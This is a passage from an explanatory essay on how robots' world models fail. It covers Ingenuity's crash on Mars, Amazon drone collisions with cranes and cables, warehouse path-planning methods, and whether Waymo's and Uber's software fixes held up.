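NASA's Ingenuity helicopter crashed on Mars with no known sensor fault. It estimated its speed using a downward-facing camera and software that tracked pebbles and other ground features from one image to the next. At a height of 12 metres, a drift of half a metre a second moves a pebble across the camera's view by about 2.4 degrees a second. Software can calculate the speed from that rate and the height, but only if the ground has features to track.

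JPL, which built Ingenuity, explains in *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024) that engineers designed the helicopter for up to five flights over flat, pebbly ground. Ingenuity made 72 flights over almost three years, and by the end it was flying over steep sand ripples with few features.

Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop. Ingenuity climbed to 12 metres, hovered and began its descent after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds, the navigation system could no longer find enough features to track. By 32 seconds, the helicopter was on the ground and had stopped communicating. Later photographs indicate it was moving sideways fast when it landed. The engineers think it most likely struck the slope of a ripple and tipped so abruptly that all four rotor blades snapped.

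The investigators had no flight recorder to examine, and other scenarios also fit the data. SpaceNews reports that fatigue or unseen damage from the previous flight could have broken the blades just before touchdown. It also reports that the project manager said the sensors still worked after the crash, which supports the view that they were sound.

Earlier flights had given some warning. Navigation problems began on Flight 70 and triggered an emergency landing on Flight 71. Ingenuity touched down moving sideways at about 2.5 metres a second, five times what its designers had allowed for. The system had detected the problem but still had to land without a reliable estimate of its speed. A robot needs a way to detect a bad estimate and something to use in its place, and Ingenuity could only detect the bad estimate. The Pendleton drones apparently had neither ability, like a software agent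 that never checks whether its last command worked.

Ingenuity's crash is weak evidence of bad design, because the helicopter was far outside its original operating limits and had already completed its mission long before, whereas Amazon's drones were on an ordinary test flight.

### The crane in Tolleson

In October 2025, two MK30s on commercial flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The table follows the NTSB's narratives, as reproduced in *Amazon MK30, N791PA, and Amazon MK30, N579PA, accident occurred on October 1* (2025).

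| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | A mobile crane arrives at a job site 1.25 miles from Amazon's drone base |
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane's crew raises the boom |
| 09:47 | The first drone departs |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits the boom |
| 09:56 | The second drone departs |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the boom |

Amazon's crews scanned the surroundings twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The crane was on site during the morning scan, but its boom was still down. When the first drone departed, that scan was nearly three hours old and the next was about two hours away. The raised boom was therefore missing from the drones' world model, just as a closed pavement can be missing from a car's map.

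The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the boom reached 197 feet. The operator also put the impacts at 150 to 165 feet, but the first drone was still at about 200 feet when its flight data stopped, 150 feet short of the crane. At cruising speed it would have covered that distance in about a second and a half, so either it dropped at least 35 feet in that time or one of the figures is wrong. It is unclear from the narratives whether the drone was trying to avoid the boom.

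An out-of-date scan can't be the whole explanation, because the MK30 also has onboard technology for detecting and avoiding obstacles, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Drone Crashes On Garage After Delivering Shampoo, Draws FAA Probe* (2026). It was daylight, with calm wind and ten miles' visibility, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of the agency's records. The drones either failed to detect a large crane or detected it and still hit it, and the NTSB's narratives don't establish which. The database lists the report on the second drone as factual, with no probable cause.

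*NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* (Shepardson, 2025) reported that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries for a day and reviewed the crashes internally. The company said it was "confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones" or their supporting technology, according to *The FAA Is Investigating Multiple Amazon Drone Crashes*. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued instead that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes seemed to indicate a systemic problem.

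The second crash supports the pilots' view, because that drone took off more than seven minutes after the first had hit the crane. Even if nobody could have prevented the first collision, the sudden loss of a drone is a good reason to hold the next one. It is unclear from the narratives whether Amazon's staff had noticed the loss, or whether any procedure required them to stop flights. Two Waymo cars had hit the same towed pickup in much the same way, several minutes apart.

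### Cables above back gardens

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone delivered a package to a back garden in Waco, Texas, where the company had begun service that month. As it climbed away, it clipped an overhead internet cable and damaged its propellers. It then made what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing", in which the drone uses its onboard perception system to find a clear spot. Amazon reported the strike to the authorities, and its spokesperson told The Independent that "this was not a crash" (*Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*). The FAA opened an investigation, but the NTSB classed the strike as a "non-action event" and did not investigate.

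A year later, on 20 November 2026, another MK30 struck a fibre-optic cable in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, also while climbing away from a delivery. The Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable* reports that the drone lost a propeller, came down on a garage or shed roof and became entangled in power lines. Amazon said nobody was hurt. A witness recalled realising before the collision, "It's going to come up under that wire" (Kimmins, 2026, *Amazon Drone's Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*).

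These strikes have at least two possible explanations. The sensors may have missed the thin cables, in which case the remedy would be better sensors. Or the software may have treated the air above as clear because the drone had just come down through it, without allowing for sideways drift. The remedy would then be a planner that climbs only through air it has checked. Without evidence of what the drones detected, neither strike counts as a documented failure of a world model.

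The MK30 can detect some objects overhead. In a test at Pendleton on 21 February 2025, Amazon's staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above a hovering MK30. The NTSB reports that the MK30 detected the other drone, descended to the ground and struck the cart on the way. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as a failure to keep clear of an obstacle. It didn't state whether the MK30 had detected the cart or explain why it took off again. The software may still have treated the MK30 as airborne, which would be the reverse of the December error.

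On 4 February 2026, an Amazon MK30 drone hit the side of an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, a crash that a thin cable can't explain. A resident's video shows the drone moving slowly towards the wall, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* (2026). Amazon said the drone was in vertical flight and that the company was investigating the cause. The video is consistent with either a false belief about position or a mechanical fault.

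Amazon says its drones now make nearly 6,000 flights a day, or about 2.2 million a year at that pace. A flaw that causes one crash per million flights would cause about two crashes a year, and a short test programme would probably miss it. As of late November 2026, federal regulators were still investigating the collisions with the crane, the Waco cable and the apartment building. A public account of what the Waco drone detected could have helped Amazon's critics and regulators judge the risk before the crash in Huntington Woods.

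## Warehouse robots: a controlled world and a thin public record

A warehouse operator controls almost everything its robots will meet, so engineers can change the surroundings until a simple world model describes them well. Amazon had less control around its drone base, where it could not stop a builder from raising a crane nearby.

### A building made to fit the model

*Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* (Hönig, Kiesel and colleagues, 2019), written partly at Amazon Robotics, describes a warehouse of this kind, where robots carry whole shelves to stations and people pick items from them. The world model is a grid of square cells, and each cell is an obstacle, a station, free floor or a storage place for a shelf. A robot has six actions: turn left, turn right, move forward one cell, pick up a shelf, put it down, or wait at a station. People appear in the model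 only at the stations. The warehouse must be laid out so that a robot parked in a storage place never blocks the others.

The robots can be very simple. *A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) describes a demonstration fleet of seven robots on a floor marked with a grid of printed tags. Only a central server has the plans, and the robots neither perceive nor communicate with each other.

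Warehouse engineers clear the building of conditions the robot's model doesn't cover, much as programmers confine a software agent to a sandbox. Operating limits, by contrast, keep the robot away from those conditions. A fixed list of categories is harmless if the building contains nothing else, but it becomes a problem when a carton falls off a shelf or a person walks into an aisle.

In some warehouses, people share the floor with the robots. *Overview* (Ma, Hönig and colleagues, 2018) describes heavy robots moving shelves "in a space inhabited by humans". Its planner lets a designer mark preferred directions of travel, or "highways", which make the robots' movements easier for people to predict. Well-chosen highways also speed up planning, because fewer robots meet head-on.

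### Planning routes for many robots

The central planner has to solve multi-agent path finding, the problem of finding routes for many robots so that none of them collide. In the standard version, time advances in equal steps, and at each step a robot either waits or moves to a neighbouring cell. Two robots collide if they are in the same cell at the same step, or if they swap cells.

Finding the quickest set of routes is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing a plan that takes less than a third longer, so nobody knows a method for either that is fast in every case. Planners nevertheless find workable routes for hundreds of robots within seconds, partly because they use a very simple model of a robot. Ma and colleagues note that planners assume all robots move at the same nominal speed and in perfect synchronisation. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) adds that planners typically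 assume infinite acceleration and perfect execution.

*Multi-Agent Path Finding with Kinematic Constraints* (Hönig, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example that shows why these assumptions matter. Five cells, A to E, form a corridor too narrow for two robots to pass, and an alcove, F, opens off C. Robot 1 must get from A to E, and robot 2 from B to D. In the best plan, robot 2 moves into the alcove to let robot 1 pass. The last two columns of the table show what happens if robot 1 starts late and robot 2 keeps to its timetable.

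| Step | Robot 2 | Robot 1, on time | Robot 1, one step late | Robot 1, two steps late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | A | A | A |
| 1 | C | B | A | A |
| 2 | F | C | B | A |
| 3 | C | D | C: collision | B |
| 4 | D | E | | C: blocked for good |

If robot 1 is one step late, both robots enter C at step 3. If it is two steps late, robot 2 leaves the alcove first and parks at D, its own goal, so robot 1 can never reach E. The layout rule about parked robots exists to prevent this kind of deadlock. With cells one metre wide and robots moving at a quarter of a metre a second, a step lasts only four seconds.

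A shorter delay can also cause a crash. Robot 1 moves into B while robot 2 is supposed to be leaving it. If the robots are 35 cm wide and start with their centres a metre apart, robot 1 will hit robot 2 after travelling 65 cm, which takes 2.6 seconds, unless robot 2 has started moving by then.

The plan is correct if its assumptions hold, but it assumes without checking that each robot has reached its cell by the scheduled time.

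### Enforcing the order instead of the clock

The standard repair keeps the order in which robots pass through each cell and drops the fixed times. In the example, robot 2 must leave B before robot 1 enters it. Robot 2 goes through C first, followed by robot 1 and then robot 2 again. Robot 1 must pass through D before robot 2 parks there. If the robots keep to that order, a delay makes them late but can't make them collide or block each other.

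Hönig and colleagues' 2016 method extracts this order from a finished plan, adds each robot's speed limits and computes new arrival times that leave a safe gap between robots. They tested it in a simulation in which two groups of ten robots swapped rooms through a narrow corridor. Half of the robots could move twice as fast as the others. When the method maximised the guaranteed gap, it guaranteed 40 cm and the robots stayed at least 53 cm apart. When it minimised travel time instead, the smallest gap was less than the width of a robot. The last robot reached its goal in 106 seconds under both schedules.

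Order alone was therefore not enough in that test, because the method still relied on predicted speeds. It assumed that a robot could change speed instantly at certain points, which no real robot can do. It was also slow with larger fleets, taking about six minutes to compute a schedule lasting 88 seconds for 100 robots in a simulated warehouse.

The 2019 method relies on robots' reports of completed moves instead of predicted speeds. It turns the plan into an "action dependency graph", which lists the actions that must finish before each action may start. The server sends a robot its next move only after the other robots have reported completing every move that must come first. A robot therefore enters a cell only after the previous robot has completely left it, however long that takes.

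The safer plans take longer. In the corridor example, robot 1 must now wait until robot 2 has left B before moving in, so the plan takes six steps instead of the original four, even if no robot is late.

Hönig and colleagues tested the 2019 method in an Amazon simulator with 50 robots, 600 shelves and eight stations, and recorded no collisions. Over 500 seconds, the stations were in use 24% of the time, compared with 9% under a simpler safe method in which every robot waits for all the others to finish each step. The researchers also ran a fleet of six real and six virtual robots, slowed one of them partway through and put a virtual obstacle in the way. Again there were no collisions, though a run of several minutes with 12 robots provides little evidence about rare failures.

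Some valid plans can't run under this rule. The standard model lets four robots in a two-by-two block each move into the next robot's cell at the same moment. Under the rule, each robot waits for the one ahead to leave, so none ever moves. Planners can rule out such plans in advance. Another solution is to add stopping points between cells, but then a robot can be at most half as wide as a cell.

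With a fixed order, one slow robot can also hold up every robot scheduled to pass after it. Changing the order partway through can create new deadlocks, and *Receding Horizon Re-Ordering of Multi-Agent Execution Schedules* presents a way to do it without that risk. Replanning all the routes instead takes time, and Ma and colleagues treat it as a last resort. In their system, a late robot first tries to catch up. If it can't, the planner recalculates the arrival times, and it looks for new routes only if that fails too. They list a water spill that makes the floor slippery as one possible cause of delay, and the planner's model doesn't include spills.

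The repair works without a model of the spill because it uses only the fact that the robot hasn't finished its move. But it still assumes that robots stay close to their planned paths and that their reports are true. The check would fail if a robot reported leaving a cell while still in it.

### How far plans still are from real fleets

Researchers can rarely test these methods on hundreds of real robots. *Advancing MAPF Toward the Real World* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SMART, a testbed that runs a planner's routes on up to 2,000 simulated robots with limited acceleration, imperfect control and delayed messages. SMART uses an action dependency graph to keep the robots in order. Yan and colleagues argue that such a graph will remain necessary however fast planners become, because faster planning can't remove communication delays.

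They also ran SMART on seven real robots in a small grid. All ten trials succeeded, and the robots took 48.5 seconds on average, compared with 45.7 in simulation. But the reported variation was 8.8 seconds for the real robots and 0.01 seconds for the simulated ones. The simulator predicted the average well but greatly understated the variation between runs, which is what matters for a plan that depends on timing. A motion-capture system also tracked the real robots' positions accurately, so the trials did not test what happens when a robot is wrong about where it is.

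A second study, *Analyzing Planner Design Trade-offs for MAPF under ADG-based Realistic Execution* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), used SMART to measure how much planning with the simplified robot model slows robots down. Its robots turned at 30 degrees a second and drove at up to half a metre a second. A right-angle turn therefore took at least three seconds, longer than crossing a one-metre cell at full speed, but the standard model treats turns as instantaneous. Including turns in the model cut the average time robots took to finish their routes by 27–33%. Adding limits on speed and acceleration cut it by a further 17–20%.

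The better models gave faster results than even the best possible plan under the standard model. Perfecting a plan is of limited use if the model leaves out something that takes up much of the robots' time. But including turns reduced the number of robots the planner could handle by up to 40%. On the warehouse map, adding limits on speed and acceleration made little difference once the model included turns, possibly because the robots' paths crossed less often there. As the theory of value equivalence suggests, whether an omission matters depends on the task.

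These experiments gave each robot a single trip, but warehouse robots receive new jobs all day. *Lifelong Scalable Multi-Agent Realistic Testbed and A Comprehensive Study on Design Choices* (2026) extends the testbed to continuous operation and lets researchers compare rules for when to replan and what to do if planning fails. The extended testbed still supports only grids in which robots move in four directions.

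Amazon has tried learning the model from data instead. It has deployed hundreds of thousands of robots in its warehouses, and *DeepFleet* (2025), by Amazon Robotics, presents four foundation models trained on recorded robot movements there. The models predict what a fleet will do next but don't direct the robots, so they are not foundation-model agents. Amazon was still developing applications for them, such as forecasting congestion and rerouting traffic.

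The researchers tested the models on seven warehouse floors, using seven days of data they had kept out of training. Each model predicted 60 seconds ahead. The most accurate one overall considered each robot and its nearby surroundings. Its predicted paths were off by an average of 8.7 metres, even after adjusting for timing differences, but its estimate of how much robots would delay each other was off by only 3.4%. Such a model could help a planner avoid traffic jams, but its path predictions are far too imprecise to keep two robots out of the same cell. To prevent that, the forecasts rely on a hand-written rule that makes each robot reserve cells before entering them and wait if another robot has already reserved one.

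The worst model treated the floor as an image, with each robot as a single pixel. Its paths were off by 25 metres, its congestion error was 187%, and its robots sometimes jumped across the floor from one second to the next. The two most promising models updated each robot when it acted, instead of assuming that all robots move in step. The models also differed in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update method.

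### What a flat scanner misses

Keeping robots in order stops them from hitting each other, but a robot needs its own sensors to protect a person in an aisle. In the 2019 system, a robot that detects an unexpected obstacle stops, discards its remaining commands and alerts the planner.

Many mobile robots detect obstacles at runtime with a safety scanner, which sweeps a laser beam through a single horizontal plane near the floor. One plane is often enough, because walls, shelf posts and the legs of a standing person all cross it. Scanning only one plane also keeps the check simple and fast.

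But the scanner can't detect anything entirely above or below that plane. Suppose it scans 20 cm above the floor, and a pallet on a rack a metre up sticks out 40 cm beyond the rack's posts. The scanner measures the distance to the posts, so a tall robot programmed to stop 30 cm from them will hit the pallet 10 cm before its stopping point. A table causes the same problem, because the scanner detects only four thin legs with clear space between them.

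The scanner is working properly in both cases. The mistake is in the world model, which treats an empty plane as empty space. Engineers can add a sensor that scans higher, or change the building again by banning loads that stick out. SafetyNow's *Warehouse Automation*, a safety-training page, lists sensor blind spots and loads that block detection among the hazards of mobile robots. None of the accident accounts below mentions an overhanging load.

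### Accidents with no established modelling cause

On 16 July 2021, a fire broke out at the online grocer Ocado's automated warehouse in Erith, south-east London. About 800 staff evacuated, and nobody was hurt. According to London Fire Brigade's *Warehouse fire* (2021), around 100 firefighters took more than 13 hours to bring the fire under control. Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributes the fire to a collision between three robots on the grid and puts the damage at less than 1% of the grid.

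A planning failure, such as a timing error, could plausibly have caused the collision, because these robots share a grid under automated control. A broken wheel, a lost message or a wrong position reading could also have caused it. Ocado's statement doesn't explain why the robots collided or how the collision started a fire. In a notice last updated the morning after the fire began, the fire brigade said the cause was under investigation. Ten days later, Logistics Matters' *Fire at Ocado’s Erith CFC* (2021) reported that the brigade still considered the cause unclear. The evidence for the collision in these accounts is Ocado's word, and none of them establishes that a modelling error caused it.

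Ocado had already lost its Andover warehouse to a fire in 2019. CIR Magazine's *Ocado warehouse fire disrupts grocery service* attributes the fire to an electrical fault, so it isn't evidence about planning either.

The evidence is weaker still for an accident at an Amazon warehouse in Robbinsville, New Jersey, in December 2018. A machine punctured a nine-ounce can of bear repellent, which contains concentrated chilli extract. Youn (2018), in *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray*, reported that 24 workers went to hospital, one in critical condition, and that 30 more were treated at the scene.

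Youn, citing officials, calls the machine a robot, but the official finding quoted in the same article refers to "an automated machine". *OSHA investigates Amazon warehouse bear spray accident that left worker critical* (2018) uses the same phrase, although the AI Incident Database, which reproduces that article, files it under "warehouse robot". The machine could have been a mobile robot, an arm or a conveyor. If its software handled a pressurised can like any other item, that would be a case of coarse consequences, but the can may just have fallen into the machine's path. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the federal investigation could take up to six months. The reports from that month do not establish that a modelling problem caused the accident, or even that the machine had a planner.

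Official injury records cover more accidents but give less detail about each. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024) searched the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, and found 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022. Mobile robots caused 23 of them, or about three a year. The 27 resulting injuries were mainly fractures of the legs and feet. Robotic arms account for about three-quarters of the claims in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001-2020*.

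The true number of accidents with mobile robots is probably higher. According to OSHA's *2024 Annual Report of work-related severe injuries and illnesses*, employers must report injuries that lead to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye. The severe injury dataset therefore omits minor injuries and near misses, and it also leaves out deaths. Robot injuries also have no standard code. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety*, from NIOSH, the US research institute for workplace safety, describes investigators in Washington State searching injury records for keywords. Such a search could easily miss a report that uses the word "cart" for the machine.

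NIOSH also told Claims Journal (2019) that injury data systems lack detailed information about these accidents. A robot could break a worker's foot because it failed to detect the worker, because it detected them but mispredicted their next step, or because its brake failed. Telling these causes apart would require logs as detailed as those from the Uber car in Tempe.

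## Did the fixes hold once robots were back in service?

After a failure, engineers can repair the world model, add an independent check, narrow the operating limits, or have the robot ask a person when it is unsure. A robotaxi company can send new software to its whole fleet within days. Finding out whether the fix works takes much longer, because the cars have to encounter similar situations many more times.

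Most of the field evidence comes from Waymo, whose cars stayed in service after their recalls. Very little comes from Cruise. It updated the software that had made its car pull over with a woman underneath, but General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before Cruise returned to driverless service.

### Uber's repaired predictions

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the Tempe crash and resumed nine months later, on 20 December 2018. By then, according to the NTSB, Uber's software predicted an object's path from all of its earlier positions, even if the object's label had changed.

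Uber tested the repair by running the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the new version would have recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. Controlled braking would have begun more than 4 seconds before impact. At 45 mph (20.1 m/s), the car would then have been at least 80 metres from her, so it could have stopped with a deceleration of only 20.1² / (2 × 80) = 2.5 m/s².

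Uber ran this simulation itself. The new software also contained other changes, so the replay doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the track history. Keeping the history matters most when labels keep changing, so the software may hardly have needed it if it labelled the woman correctly from 88 metres away. Uber's engineers had also repaired the software after this crash and knew exactly which scene it would face, so we should expect it to pass the replay.

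The road tests provide little more evidence. Uber resumed testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a 25 mph limit, and that was still its top testing speed at the end of August 2019. Stopping from 45 mph takes more than three times the distance needed at 25 mph, so a clean record on the loop would not have shown that the fix worked at the speed of the Tempe crash.

### Emergency braking and extra sensors

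Uber also removed the one-second delay before emergency braking and let the car brake hard even when it could no longer avoid a collision. It raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 to 20 m/s³. If the maximum deceleration stayed at 7 m/s², the higher limit would let the car start braking as late as 1.6 seconds before impact and still stop in time, compared with 2.1 seconds before the change.

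In Tempe, the system detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. With the new braking but the old predictions, the car would still have hit the woman, but at about 24 mph instead of 39. Preventing the crash would also have required better predictions.

Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay, along with the other changes, had not increased false alarms at speeds up to 25 mph. That is useful evidence for slow streets, but false alarms are more dangerous at 45 mph.

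Volvo's own emergency braking now stayed on while Uber's system drove. Uber moved its radars to another frequency so they wouldn't interfere with Volvo's, and the two companies agreed which system would take priority when both sent a braking command. Such a runtime check is useful because it doesn't depend on why Uber's software made a bad prediction. Volvo's simulations and Thatcham's track test, described earlier, suggest it would have helped in Tempe. The NTSB's account doesn't include how often Volvo's system intervened after testing resumed.

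Amazon took a similar approach with its MK30 drones, adding sensor inputs to the altitude system after two of them switched off in the air. The later collisions with a crane, cables and an apartment building don't appear to involve the same failure. This is mildly encouraging, but the original fault may occur only in rain or dust, so the total number of flights since then would be a poor measure of how well Amazon has tested the fix.

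### Floods outside the forecast

Waymo's flood recall relied on narrower operating limits, which kept the fleet away from fast roads when flood risk was high. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that floodwater swept an empty Waymo car into a creek in San Antonio. This was probably the car that drove into deep water on 20 April 2026.

The limits failed a month later, on 20 May, when an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded road during storms in Atlanta and got stuck. Knudsen, a passenger in another car, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that her car had got stuck in a flooded church parking lot while trying to pull over for safety. About 15 minutes later, it drove into a flooded road at normal speed.

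Waymo said the storm was so sudden that Atlanta flooded before any flash flood advisory went out, and that official alerts were only one of its inputs. But the limits evidently depended on a person or system predicting the flood. Waymo did not answer the newspaper's question about how a car would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather forecast would cover.

The limits also applied only to faster roads, so they would not have covered the church parking lot Knudsen described. In the defect that led to the recall, the car slowed down, but Knudsen remembered hers entering the second flood at normal speed. If she was right, the car may not have recognised the water at all, and a rule for responding to detected water would not have helped.

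Waymo responded by suspending service over a wider area. Transport Topics reported five cities, and a few days later Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reported six, possibly because Waymo had added one. Suspending service prevents cars from driving into floods, but it isn't evidence that their world model has improved.

Waymo gave no date for a final remedy in its May filing, and NHTSA required an amended report describing one.

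### School buses after the November 2025 update

Waymo installed the repair for its school bus recall between 5 and 17 November 2025. In December, the company said the update had meaningfully improved performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses illegally. According to The Robot Report, the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote that it had recorded 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo had assured it that updates would solve the problem. Waymo installed the update gradually, so some of the cars involved in those five passings may not have had it yet. But the gradual installation can't explain two more passings in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026.

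NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars on 6 November 2026 and announced it three days later. The agency is examining whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

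The published counts differ partly because they measure different things:

- Waymo's 12 are traffic citations that the company linked to the defect, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025.
- Austin's 19 are passings recorded by the school district, whether or not they led to a citation. Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) put the number at 20 by early January.
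- Atlanta's public schools recorded another six.
- NHTSA's query lists eight citations from the Austin district but keeps the total number of incidents confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

The query also covers 172 fewer cars than the 3,067 in the recall, perhaps because Waymo had retired some of them.

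The update didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced it. Only eight weeks passed between the first known event, on 22 September, and the end of the installation. If NHTSA's count runs until the query opened, the period afterwards includes about 37 weeks of school. If 60% of the incidents came after the update, the weekly rate fell by about two-thirds, but if 90% did, the rate roughly doubled. Both are consistent with "most" incidents coming after the update, and without the confidential total nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell which is closer. The number of miles driven also matters. When NHTSA first investigated in October 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

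Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March. A long run without citations would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that every car stopped for school buses, because a citation requires someone to record the car and report it, and schools close for the summer. A recall query is also not a finding that the remedy failed.

### When the remote assistant is wrong

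The school bus passing on 12 January 2026 had a different cause from the one Waymo had fixed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes a school bus picking up students on a four-lane street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

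The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car had obeyed the law until it received that answer, but four other vehicles had already passed the bus illegally. A fifth also passed it. There were no collisions.

The NTSB has not yet established why the assistant gave the wrong answer. The car added that answer to its world model without checking it, much as Amazon's drones relied on a false altitude reading when they stopped their propellers. The November update could have worked as Waymo intended and still not prevented this passing, because the car could move without mistakenly trying to clear the way.

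A false "no" is also much more dangerous than a false "yes", because it sends the car past a bus that children are boarding, while a false "yes" only keeps an empty car waiting for a minute. The car could require stronger evidence for "no", such as its own cameras detecting that the lights are off and the arms have folded in. Asking a second assistant would help less if both were looking at the same poor video.

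Knudsen said a customer service agent in Atlanta had manually reversed her car out of the flooded parking lot, but a Waymo spokesperson told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that remote staff can suggest manoeuvres and provide context but don't drive the cars, and that "the Waymo Driver is always in control". This fits the usual definition of remote assistance. In Austin, though, the car's software did the driving, and the remote assistant's answer determined whether it moved.

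Helping a robot through one situation may not help it in the next. After getting out of the parking lot, Knudsen's car drove into another flood.

Remote assistance can also run short when many cars need it at once. During San Francisco's power cut of December 2025, cars that met dark traffic lights created a backlog of requests. Suppose 100 cars ask for help at the same moment and 20 assistants each take 30 seconds per answer. The last cars wait two and a half minutes, possibly at a junction, and may ask again at the next dark light. The average number of requests on a normal day is therefore a poor guide to how many assistants the company needs.

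### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo changed its freeway driving several times in 2026, and its cars went on entering closed lanes.

| Change | Entries into closed lanes or construction zones afterwards |
|---|---|
| After 19 April: temporary limits, then better awareness of closures | 7 on 18 May |
| 16–29 June: software that recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority | 8 from 1 October to 6 November |
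| 6 November: update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | 3 on 9 November |
| Mid-November: driverless freeway driving suspended | Not applicable |

As part of the June remedy, Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that had already entered a construction zone. The company began resuming freeway driving on 25 June.

The later entries come from Waymo's November recall, as quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). On 9 November, the three cars entered lanes that workers had marked with cones, as seven cars had done in May. Waymo's phrase for the 6 November update was "reduce exposure", which suggests that the update mainly kept cars away from closures and did less to help them recognise one.

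The dates are hard to reconcile. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). These may be three of the eight earlier entries, or they may be the 9 November cars under a different date. The total in the recall is 11 either way, but the date matters for judging the 6 November update, which could not have prevented entries on 5 November.

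The day after the Burlingame entries, according to the DMV's dates, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, that the incidents came after corrective actions for the May entries.

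The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo suspended its freeway service in the rest of the country as well. That service had covered the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November and announced them the next day. Each appears to cover Waymo's whole fleet of 4,488 cars, as Rivers reports. One concerns closed freeway lanes and has no final remedy. The other concerns cars that didn't stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had already fixed that problem in software when it filed, but the fix is too recent to have a field record.

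The June remedy may have helped somewhat, but it fell well short of solving the problem. Waymo's recall reports list 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet grew by 16% between the two reports, so the number per car fell by about a quarter. This comparison is shaky, because the company restricted freeway driving for part of the spring and the first report mentions "other events" without counting them. Entries per freeway mile would be a better measure, but neither report gives freeway mileage.

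Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. It stressed that the Route 101 entries caused no injuries or collisions, and described the recalls as standard steps in its approach to safety. Nobody was hurt, but 11 entries in under six weeks, after a recall for the same behaviour, are hard to call isolated. Waymo also points to its low overall crash rate, but that doesn't show whether a particular repair worked.

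To resume service on California's freeways, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has set no date for a decision. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

### Patching one case or covering a class

A patch corrects the behaviour that engineers found in one incident. A repair that covers a class of failures also works in other situations with the same underlying problem. The same update can do both to different degrees, and its description often doesn't show how far it does each.

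The fixes Uber chose after the Tempe crash cover different ranges of errors. Adding jaywalking to the list of pedestrian goals helps with people crossing away from a crosswalk, provided the software recognises them as people. Keeping the track history helps with any moving object whose label changes, including objects nobody anticipated. Volvo's emergency braking covers still more causes of error, but only when it detects the obstacle in time.

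Waymo's school bus update removed one reason for a car to move while a bus had its stop arm out. To cover every reason, a rule would have to forbid the car to move past such a bus at all, and a separate mechanism would have to enforce it after all other software and remote assistants had provided their input. The car would still not apply the rule if it failed to recognise the stop arm or mistook the school bus for an ordinary bus.

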